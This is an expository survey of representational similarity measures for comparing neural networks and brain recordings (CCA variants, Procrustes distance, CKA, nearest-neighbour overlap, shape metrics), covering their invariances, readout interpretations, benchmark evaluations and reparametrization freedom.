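Linear regression predicts each unit in one system from a weighted sum of the units in the other. The score, R², is the share of variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (the smallest possible ‖Y − XB‖²) / ‖Y‖²,

where B is the table of weights. The score ignores any invertible linear map of the predicting system, since the weights can compensate, but only rotation and uniform scaling of the predicted one. It also depends on the direction of prediction. In the photograph example, the network explains 0.96 of the variance in the brain area, and the brain area explains all of the variance in the network. That perfect score means nothing, because three neurons can fit any set of centred values for four inputs. Shuffling the photographs would not lower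 it.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the systems symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller system has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares, and it does not change under any invertible linear map of either system. In the example, the score is again trivially 1, for the same reason.

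Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce the influence of unimportant directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the directions that together explain a fixed share of each system's variance, usually 99%, and discards the rest as noise before applying CCA. In the example, this removes one direction from the brain area. That direction contains only 0.14% of the area's variance, but plain CCA gave it as much weight as any other. Without it, the average correlation falls from 1 to 0.63. SVCCA ignores an invertible linear map only if the map does not change which directions are kept.

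Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of one system's activity. It computes these weights by summing absolute values over units. Rotating the axes changes this sum, just as it changes city-block distance, so PWCCA is not invariant to rotation. It is also asymmetric, because the weights come from only one system.

Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. The analyst turns one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what mismatch remains:

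distance = the smallest possible ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q.

If the systems have different numbers of units, the analyst can add columns of zeros to the smaller one. The distance depends on the overall scale of each system unless each table is first divided by its length. After that division, the angle that remains between the tables is often easier to report, and in the example it is 24 degrees. Scaling is easy to overlook. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* uses a score equal to 1 minus the squared mismatch divided by ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖², and describes a high score as agreement up to rotation and scaling. But without prior normalisation, a representation and a copy of it ten times larger would score only 0.20.

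Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, prove that Procrustes distance, although defined by fitting a rotation, can be computed from the tables K and L alone. It equals the two tables' Bures distance, a measure from quantum information theory. Two systems therefore have identical Euclidean RDMs exactly when their Procrustes distance is zero.

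When the Procrustes distance is not zero, it and CKA weight shared structure differently. Both use the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the systems vary together along matched directions. The agreement term in Procrustes distance is the sum of these values, while the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. In the example, the values are 108.6 and 3.0. The weaker direction supplies 2.7% of the sum but less than 0.1% of the sum of squares, so a change in it would barely affect CKA.

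### Comparing nearest neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses even less of the geometry. For each input, the analyst finds its k nearest neighbours in each system and counts how many appear in both lists. The score is the average count divided by k:

mKNN = the average over inputs of (the number of shared neighbours) / k.

If two systems share five of an input's ten nearest neighbours, that input contributes 0.5. A common variant, the Jaccard score, divides the five shared neighbours by the 15 distinct neighbours in the two lists combined, which gives 0.33.

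mKNN uses only the identity of each input's k nearest neighbours, so any change that preserves the order of distances from each input leaves it unchanged. It ignores how far away the neighbours are, how they are ordered, and where the remaining inputs lie. Two systems could agree on every small cluster of inputs but arrange the clusters quite differently, and still get a perfect score. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for CKNNA, a hybrid that computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both systems. CKNNA keeps the local emphasis of mKNN but also uses the sizes of the inner products.

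### The invariances side by side

The first three columns of this table largely follow the lists in Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al. The last column follows from the formulas. RDM correlation and mKNN are assumed to use Euclidean distance.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Any order-preserving change of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDM correlation (Pearson) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
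| RDM correlation (rank) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RBF CKA | Yes | If σ scales with the distances | No | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions | No |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after normalisation | No | No |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | Predicting system only | No |
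| mKNN | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

We can see the practical effect by applying the measures to the photograph example before and after multiplying the network's second unit by four.

| Measure | Original network and brain area | After multiplying the second unit by four |
|---|---|---|
| RDM correlation (Pearson) | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| RDM correlation (rank) | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.95 | 0.37 |
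| Procrustes angle | 24° | 55° |
| mKNN, with k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regression, network predicting brain area | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |

The network contains the same information in both columns. The main disagreement about invariance is whether the two columns should have the same scores.

### Whether a score should ignore every invertible linear map

Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA for comparing networks in 2017, argued that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear map A, because the next layer could undo it, just as it could undo the stretch in the photograph example. That layer starts by multiplying the activations X by a table of weights W, so replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product, and everything computed from it, unchanged.

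Kornblith and colleagues accept that this is intuitive, but prove that any score with this invariance fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Take *n* inputs and two layers, each with *n* units, whose activation tables X and Y have no redundant rows. Then X has an inverse, and the map A = X⁻¹Y turns X into Y. A score that is unchanged by any invertible linear map therefore cannot distinguish X from Y. The same holds for layers with more than *n* units. Y could come from a well-trained network or a random number generator, and its score against any third system would be the same as X's. Centring removes one degree of freedom, which is why three neurons were enough to give a meaningless perfect score with four photographs.

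The theorem applies to every possible score with this invariance. Its practical importance depends on how the number of units compares with the number of inputs. A language model layer with 768 units doesn't have this problem if the analyst uses 100,000 tokens. The problem can arise in an image-processing layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, which has 65,536 activations per image, or in an fMRI study that records thousands of voxels for a few hundred images. Scores also become inflated well before the number of units reaches the number of inputs, as the later section on width explains.

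An analyst could respond by showing the systems more inputs. If that is impossible, the usual remedies are to discard low-variance directions, as SVCCA does, or to penalise large weights when fitting the match. Both use the scale of the activations to decide which directions count, so they lose some of the invariance they are meant to preserve.

A score that ignores both rotations and separate rescalings of individual units also ignores every invertible linear map, because every such map is a rotation followed by a separate rescaling of each axis and then another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). The theorem therefore applies to it. An analyst can avoid the theorem by using a score that changes under rotation. Standardising each unit, as Timkey and van Schijndel did with language models, has this effect because the result then depends on which directions happen to be units.

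Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale is informative. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes what later layers learn. Networks trained from different random starting values also develop similar high-variance directions. A score that ignores scale cannot distinguish two networks that agree only on these directions from two that agree only on their smallest ones. Linear CKA can. If λ_i is the variance of X along its i-th principal direction (up to a constant), μ_j is the same for Y, and c_ij is the correlation between the inputs' positions along those two directions, then

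mean squared CCA = (the sum of c_ij²) / (the number of units in the smaller system),

linear CKA = (the sum of λ_i × μ_j × c_ij²) / (√(the sum of λ_i²) × √(the sum of μ_j²)).

CKA is thus a version of CCA in which each direction counts in proportion to its variance.

This is a good reason to use CKA to study how networks learn, but a weaker one for using it to study what a trained network computes, since the next layer can amplify a small direction as easily as a large one. The example network and its stretched copy have a linear CKA of only 0.49. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features changes how much they contribute to linear CKA, just as rescaling them does. Replacing the second unit with sixteen identical copies would have the same effect on the score as multiplying that unit by four. Whether a model's outputs justify ignoring such changes depends on its architecture,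 which a later section discusses.

Measures that ignore rotation can also treat too many representations as equivalent. In an image-processing layer, each activation belongs to a position in the image. If the analyst puts all the activations in a single vector, shuffling the positions in the same way for every image counts as a rotation, because it only reorders the units. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show that measures applied to such vectors treat coherent and scrambled images as equivalent. They propose a stricter version that allows rotations among channels but keeps the positions fixed.

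### Shape metrics and the triangle inequality

That stricter version belongs to a family that Williams and colleagues call generalized shape metrics. A metric is a distance that is zero only between equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

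To build such a metric, the analyst applies a fixed transformation to each system, such as centring, and chooses a set of permitted alignments. The analyst then finds the alignment that brings the systems closest and takes the remaining distance or angle. Williams and colleagues prove that the result is a metric if the alignments preserve distances and form a group, meaning that the set also contains the reverse of each alignment and the combination of any two. All rotations and reflections together form a group, and so do all reorderings of units. Arbitrary stretches do not preserve distances. If they were permitted, the analyst could shrink one system's points almost to nothing, and the mismatch would depend on which system was shrunk.

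A metric can still ignore invertible linear maps if each system is whitened before the two are aligned. Whitening rescales a system's activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Williams and colleagues control the amount of whitening with a setting α between 0 and 1. They multiply the centred activations X by αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. At α = 1 there is no whitening, and the measure is the Procrustes angle. At α = 0 whitening is complete, and the cosine of the angle is the average canonical correlation. Intermediate values give a penalised form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The more freedom the alignment has, the more inputs the analyst needs for a stable estimate.

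Subtracting a similarity score from 1 turns it into a distance, but for many familiar scores that distance violates the triangle inequality. Suppose the angles between systems A and B and between B and C are both 30 degrees, and the angle between A and C is 60 degrees. One minus the cosine gives distances of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, so the direct route from A to C is almost twice as long as the route through B. Using the angle itself as the distance avoids this, since 30 + 30 = 60. The same fix works for linear CKA, which is also a cosine.

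The triangle inequality matters when researchers compare many systems at once. A clustering algorithm that groups A and C because both are close to B relies on A and C being reasonably close to each other. Williams and colleagues looked for violations in recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain. When they measured distance as one minus the average correlation after alignment, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions were involved in at least one violation. With RSA using rank correlation, 14 pairs were. Among 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks from a public collection, the figure was 10,128, or about 10%. Switching to the angle also changed how a standard algorithm grouped the brain regions, and the two resulting trees were about 85% similar.

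A proper metric lets researchers treat each system as a point on a map. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough to reproduce most distances well, but a two-dimensional map distorted them badly. They could predict a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy of the mouse brain from its position on the map, and an artificial network's accuracy from its position. The triangle inequality makes distances consistent with each other, but it does not help researchers choose between α = 0 and α = 1, because both give a metric.

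### What a score implies about readouts

A CKA of 0.95 is hard to interpret directly, and it does not mean that two systems share 95% of their information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives the score a more concrete meaning in terms of linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a system's activations.

Suppose a task assigns a target number to each of M inputs, such as +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Call the list of targets z. For system X, find the weights w that maximise

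(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards a readout, Xw, that agrees with the targets. The second is a penalty, and the choice of G determines what it penalises. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz, so the readout is K_X z, where K_X = (1/M) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. The same steps for the other system give K_Y z. Multiplying the two readouts input by input and adding up the products gives their agreement on this task:

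agreement = zᵀK_X K_Y z.

We can average the agreement over random tasks in which every target has mean 0 and variance 1, and the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated. The product of targets for two different inputs then averages to 0, and a squared target averages to 1. The average agreement is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of K_X K_Y, which equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the products of matching entries in K_X and K_Y. We then normalise this score using each system's average agreement with itself.

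The choice of penalty determines the measure. If G penalises only the size of the weights, the score is linear CKA. If G is the covariance of the system's own activations, it penalises only the size of the readout, and the score is the mean squared canonical correlation. Combining the two penalties gives ridge regression, and the average squared difference between the readouts is then the squared GULP distance.

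The photograph example shows why the penalty matters. The network's first unit separates animals from vehicles, and its second separates the dog and the car from the cat and the truck. Under the CKA penalty, the sizes of the readouts for these two tasks are in the ratio 144 to 25, because a small weight on the first unit produces a large output. Under the CCA penalty, the two readouts are the same size. A third task, separating the dog and the truck from the cat and the car, gives a readout of zero under either penalty, because no weighted sum of the two units can do it.

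Harvey and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance limits how far readouts can differ on average, although it is not itself an average of this kind. If each table K is scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and P is the Procrustes distance between the two systems, then the average squared difference between their readouts lies between P⁴/R and (4P² − P⁴)/R. R is the effective dimension (participation ratio) of K_X − K_Y, or roughly the number of directions over which the two tables differ. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees similar readouts on average, but when R is large, similar readouts do not guarantee a small Procrustes distance. For P = 1, the average squared difference lies between 0.5 and 1.5 if R is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 if R is 50. Many small geometric differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance while barely affecting a typical readout.

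*Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (Schütt, 2024) also starts from linear readouts but compares their whole distribution. Random weights give each system a probability distribution over possible outputs for the chosen inputs. The distance between two systems measures how well an observer could tell which one had produced a given set of outputs. It obeys the triangle inequality and, like linear CKA, depends only on the systems' inner products. Schütt found that the distance broadly agreed with existing measures on image-processing networks but was more stringent.

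Linear CKA, CCA and GULP, as derived here, all assume the same family of tasks and differ only in the penalty. In that family, the correct answer for one input gives no information about the answer for any other, so grouping the dog with the truck is as likely as grouping it with the cat. Real tasks are rarely like this. Harvey and colleagues show how to assume instead that similar inputs tend to have similar answers, by inserting a table of the correlations between answers into the formula. An analyst can also fix a single task in advance. With the CKA penalty, the readouts from the example network and the brain area have a cosine of 0.98 when the task is to separate animals from vehicles, and 0.23 when it is to separate the dog and the car from the cat and the truck. Stretching the network's second unit changes neither cosine, but it lowers linear CKA from 0.95 to 0.37 because it gives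 more weight to the task on which the two systems disagree.

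## Tests of the measures on cases where the answer is known

Stretching one unit of the four-photograph network lowered linear CKA from 0.95 to 0.37 and left CCA at 1. We can see from the formulas why the two scores differ, but not which one better describes how similar the networks are. To decide that, we would need to know the networks' similarity independently of any such score, and nobody does. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, attribute this to the many ways models can differ, including in accuracy, robustness, training data and reliance on texture or shape.

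Researchers test similarity measures on cases where they are willing to say in advance which networks should count as similar. When Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA, they trained networks of one design from different random starting values and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA matched layers reliably, while CCA and linear regression did not. The test assumes that layers at the same depth have learned much the same thing, which is plausible but is itself a claim about similarity.

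### Random seeds and deleted components

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) borrows the terms "specificity" and "sensitivity" from statistics. A measure has specificity if it is unaffected by changes that don't matter, and sensitivity if it responds to changes that do.

One test of specificity used five pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values. By PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of the same model. With Procrustes distance, the difference between layers exceeded the difference between seeds only for layers four or five apart.

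To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, which are the directions along which its responses vary, starting with those that account for the least variation. After each deletion they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads only the layer's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. For the last layer of BERT, the probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

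| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA therefore did badly on the first test and CKA on the second. Both tests depend on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also built a version that measures this. They collect many representations, find each one's accuracy on some task, and take the most accurate as a reference. They then compute the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy. These are some of the correlations for language models:

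| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

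Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it is consistently close to the best measure, but its lead is small. It averages 0.58 over all the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and on image networks Procrustes and CKA both score about 0.30. The scores depend far more on the task than on the measure, and every measure does poorly on the last two rows.

The third row undermines the original specificity test. It uses 100 copies of BERT that differ only in the seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They judge ordinary sentence pairs about equally well, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share many words although the first sentence doesn't imply the second. PWCCA tracked these differences best, so some of the sensitivity to seeds that had counted against it reflected real differences between the models.

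### Six tests and 24 measures

The ReSi benchmark extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare ten networks that differ only in their random seeds, and check whether a measure tracks differences in their accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three more tests each group networks by one aspect of their training: whether the labels were true or partly random, whether a planted cue revealed the label, or how much variation was added to the training data. A measure passes these three if it rates networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. It passes the sixth test if it rates nearby layers of a network as more similar than distant ones.

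No measure is best in all three domains. Averaged over all tests, linear CKA ranks first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. The Jaccard version of nearest-neighbour overlap does best on images. Procrustes distance is consistently in the top half, while standard RSA and SVCCA don't stand out. The next table gives some results for one architecture per domain. "Predictions" is the rank correlation between a measure's scores and differences in individual predictions, and "labels" is how well a measure separates networks by the randomness of their training labels, with 1 as the best score.

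| Measure | Predictions: graphs | Predictions: text | Predictions: images | Labels: graphs | Labels: text | Labels: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Procrustes, not normalised | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
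| Jaccard | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude difference | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.38 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the analyst normalises the activations first. Normalising raises the correlation with predictions on graphs from −0.18 to 0.63 but lowers the label score on text from 0.86 to 0.49. The overall scale of the activations evidently contains information about whether a language model has memorised random labels, and normalising removes it.

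Magnitude difference (last row) compares only the overall size of the two systems' activations and ignores how the inputs are arranged. It still separates the image networks perfectly, as CKA does, because training on random labels changes the size of the activations. A measure can therefore pass a test built on a training method by detecting just one side effect of that method.

Another problem with the accuracy test is that equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks work alike. Two networks that each classify 90% of images correctly may agree on every image or disagree on as many as 20%. In the detailed results, the measures' correlations with accuracy differences range from −0.38 to 0.42. Comparing individual predictions is a finer test, but Klabunde and colleagues note that predictions may differ because of the final classifier rather than the representation feeding it. They also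 tested only last-layer representations, so a high rank in ReSi is weak evidence for using a measure in the middle of a network.

Researchers still treat these benchmarks as the standard public tests. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) evaluates a new family of measures on ReSi and the tests by Ding and colleagues, and calls the performance of similarity measures "very task-dependent".

### Agreement with behaviour and with model families

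Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, judged similarity measures by how well they matched the networks' behaviour. They tested 19 image networks on 20 classification datasets, including silhouettes, stylised pictures, faces and flowers. For each network they trained a linear readout, usually on the last layer before the output. They then compared which images two networks got wrong, which classes the networks confused and how strongly the networks favoured each answer. They correlated these behavioural similarities with the representational similarities across all pairs of networks.

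Procrustes distance had the highest average correlation with behaviour, at 0.70, followed by linear CKA at 0.66 and RSA at 0.53. Linear predictivity, the regression score that neuroscientists often use, reached only 0.30, and CCA 0.22. The average correlation among the behavioural measures was 0.85, compared with 0.58 among the representational measures.

The coarse division between trained and untrained networks may account for much of this ranking. The models included untrained versions of four architectures, which behave unlike trained ones. Bo and colleagues measured how well each score separates the two groups using d′, the difference between the average similarity within groups and between groups, in units of standard deviation. Procrustes distance had a d′ of 3.73, while linear predictivity had only 0.55, partly because trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones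 well. A measure could therefore match behaviour fairly well just by detecting which networks were untrained, as with the split between animals and vehicles in the photograph example. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer distinctions.

The linear readout may also favour some measures. Linear CKA reflects agreement between linear readouts with small weights, so if training keeps the readout's weights small, some agreement between linear CKA and behaviour is true by construction. Bo and colleagues warn that a readout using only a few units could give a different ranking.

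Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, used model families as the standard instead. They compared 35 image networks from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels, to test how well four measures separated the families. One of the four, soft matching, pairs each unit in one network with a weighted set of units in the other. In the table below, the silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when networks are much closer to their own family than to another. The last column is the probability that two random networks from the same family get a higher similarity score than two from different families.

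| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Among the three measures that fit one network to another, those with more restricted fits separate the families better. A flexible fit can remove the differences between families.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bo and colleagues, who found that architecture has little effect on behaviour. Even their best behavioural measure separated convolutional networks from transformers with a d′ of only 0.61. A measure that separates architectures sharply is therefore responding to differences that barely affect what the networks do. Sharp separation is useful for identifying an unknown network's design, but it is a poor basis for choosing a measure to test whether different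 designs converge, because the choice would already favour a negative answer. Wu and colleagues accept that their standard is a human intuition and that networks from different families may sometimes represent inputs in similar ways.

A network's architecture is known, so it can be used to test the measures. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) replaced brain recordings with activations from a known network and checked whether each measure could pick that network's architecture out of six candidates. In most cases the correct candidate differed from the target only in its random seed. For several layers, linear regression picked the wrong architecture. It matched ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, to CORnet-S, which has them, so a neuroscientist relying on it would have inferred feedback that wasn't there. CKA picked the correct architecture in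 every case tested, although some wrong candidates came close. Failing this test shows only that a measure is wrong about architecture. If two architectures had learned the same representation, a measure that couldn't tell them apart would be right about the representation.

### Changing the score while keeping the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, began with a representation and changed it in ways that need not affect what a network does. Their main theorem concerns moving some of the inputs' responses together, all by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

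(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / the average squared length of all responses) × √(the effective dimension),

where ρ is the share of responses left in place and m is their average, both taken from the centred original. After a large shift, nearly all the variance in the copy lies along the line between the moved and unmoved groups. CKA then reports only how well the original arrangement reflects that division, and everything else the two copies share drops out.

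Moving the response to a single input can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose an analyst uses 10,000 inputs, the representation has an effective dimension of 100, and one response of average length moves very far away. Centring makes moving one response equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ is 1/10,000 and CKA approaches about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 responses haven't changed relative to each other. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

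Davari and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two groups of 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions. As they moved one group away from the other, CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell, except with a narrow bandwidth. They repeated the experiment with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, moving one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

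They also retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted between its own layers while keeping its outputs almost the same. Making all the layers score as similar lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and making them all score as different lowered it to 85.4%. They also made the table of scores resemble a carrot or a Christmas tree, at similar accuracy. In one of these networks, they found that training had moved part of a single class far from the rest, as in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify how to change the scores.

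CKA can also be high for layers that differ substantially. Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of a normally trained network, a network that had memorised random labels and an untrained network. CKA between them was fairly high, although their filters (the small patterns that a layer detects) looked very different and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

Moving a class changes the geometry, so a low CKA score is a mistake only if CKA is supposed to measure similarity of function. Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may never occur in many applications. Their advice to be careful applies most to models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded from public collections.

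### Fitting noise to brain recordings

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, asked what a high similarity score guarantees. For each recording from five experiments on monkeys, they generated random noise with the same number of inputs and units. They adjusted the noise step by step to make it more similar to the recording, and tested along the way whether a classifier could read the task variables from it.

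One recording came from the frontal eye field of monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The artificial data scored close to 1 on CKA and ordinary linear regression, yet a classifier could still be less accurate at reading the current rule (colour or motion) from them than from the real recording. Regression with cross-validation and a penalty on large weights could fail in the same way.

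No single threshold marks a good score. In a similar experiment with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which the artificial data contained 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. On a Procrustes scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0.5 was enough for that dataset, but 0.8 was needed for the frontal eye field data.

The reason lies in the order in which the artificial data acquires the recording's principal components. Under every measure, the largest component comes first. Procrustes brings in smaller ones much earlier than CKA does. If the analyst replaces component k with unrelated noise of the same variance, and λ_i is the variance of component i, then

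linear CKA ≈ (the sum of λ_i² without component k) / (the sum of all λ_i²),

cosine of the Procrustes angle ≈ (the sum of λ_i without component k) / (the sum of all λ_i).

In the photograph example, the variances of the network's two units are in the ratio 144 to 25. Changing the second unit's activations from 1, 6, 1, 6 to 1, 6, 6, 1 makes them uncorrelated with the originals. A weighted sum of the units could separate the dog and the car from the cat and the truck before this change, but not after it. CKA between the two versions is still 0.97, while the Procrustes angle is 32 degrees, or 0.65 on the rescaled score. Cloos and colleagues also optimised two measures at once and found, for the frontal eye field data, that a high Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA but not the reverse.

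Optimised noise is not a plausible model of the brain. A network trained on a real task was not built to exploit the measure, so if it scores well, it is more likely than the noise to contain the task information. The experiment shows that a high score can occur without that information, but it does not measure how often this happens among trained networks. Cloos and colleagues add that the order in which components appear may partly reflect the optimisation method they used.

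### Whether behaviour can serve as the standard

Many of these tests rely on behaviour, either as the standard itself or to decide whether a change matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a reason to expect that similar representations imply similar behaviour, but not the reverse. It defines representational similarity by the task of reconstructing the whole input, and proves that two systems similar in this strict sense are similar on every task derived from the input. Similarity on one task guarantees much less, because two networks can both recognise dogs perfectly while one retains the background and the other discards it.

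A measure that finds a difference between two networks with identical behaviour may therefore be right. It still scores lower in the benchmarks, because they use correlations, which fall whether a measure finds less similarity than the behaviour suggests or more. Bo and colleagues recognise that networks can behave alike but work differently inside, and they are mainly concerned about high similarity between networks that behave differently. Their statistic doesn't separate the two kinds of mismatch.

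Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how large the gap between geometry and behaviour can be. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, for which they could describe every solution to a task exactly. One solution solved its task perfectly while its hidden-layer responses formed the shape of an elephant. Such arrangements are compatible with low error on new data and with robustness to noisy inputs. Requiring the smallest possible weights rules them out, because the task and the inputs then determine all the inner products between responses. Many training methods favour small weights, which may help explain why geometry and behaviour correlate as well as they do in practice.

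Direct tests of function can also mislead. In model stitching, a researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that can be stitched together even though they solve the same task from different visual cues. It agrees with earlier researchers that the apparent similarity is misleading.

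A measure's success on a benchmark is therefore good evidence only for uses that resemble the benchmark. Procrustes distance and CKA are reasonable choices for telling trained image networks from untrained ones, and RSA for sorting image networks by family, but these results don't show which measure to trust for the middle layers of a language model. In that case, it makes more sense to test whether the particular conclusion depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) did this for an earlier finding, based on CKA, that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images have similar representations. On a fixed dataset, several other measures gave much the same result. Such agreement is most convincing when the measures have different weaknesses. CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distances all give more weight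 to directions with large activations, so their agreement can't rule out that the scale of those activations produced the result.

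## Why a model's outputs do not fix its internal distances

As Raghu and colleagues pointed out, the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map of a representation. If a layer represents an input x as h(x), and the network's outputs are Wh(x), where W is a matrix of weights, then replacing h(x) with Vh(x) and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged for any invertible matrix V. This is the layer's reparametrization freedom. Many papers call it gauge freedom, a physics term for a choice of coordinates that affects nothing observable.

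For example, suppose a layer with two units represents three inputs as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the network has one output with weights (2, 3). If V multiplies the first unit by ten and leaves the second unchanged, the weights become (0.2, 3).

| | Original | After applying V |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the three inputs | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Cosine similarity, third input and first | 0.71 | 0.995 |
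| Cosine similarity, third input and second | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Euclidean distance, third input and first | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance, third input and second | 1 | 10 |

At first the third input is equally similar to the other two. After the change it points almost the same way as the first and is nearly perpendicular to the second. Multiplying the second unit by ten instead would have made the third input similar to the second and dissimilar to the first. The outputs give no reason to prefer any of these versions.

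Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, describes transforming a representation as a change of ruler. The inner product of two transformed vectors Vu and Vv is uᵀGv, where G = VᵀV. Transforming the representation by V and using the ordinary inner product gives the same result as leaving the representation unchanged and using G. The ordinary Euclidean inner product is the case where G is the identity matrix, and the network's function gives no reason to prefer that case.

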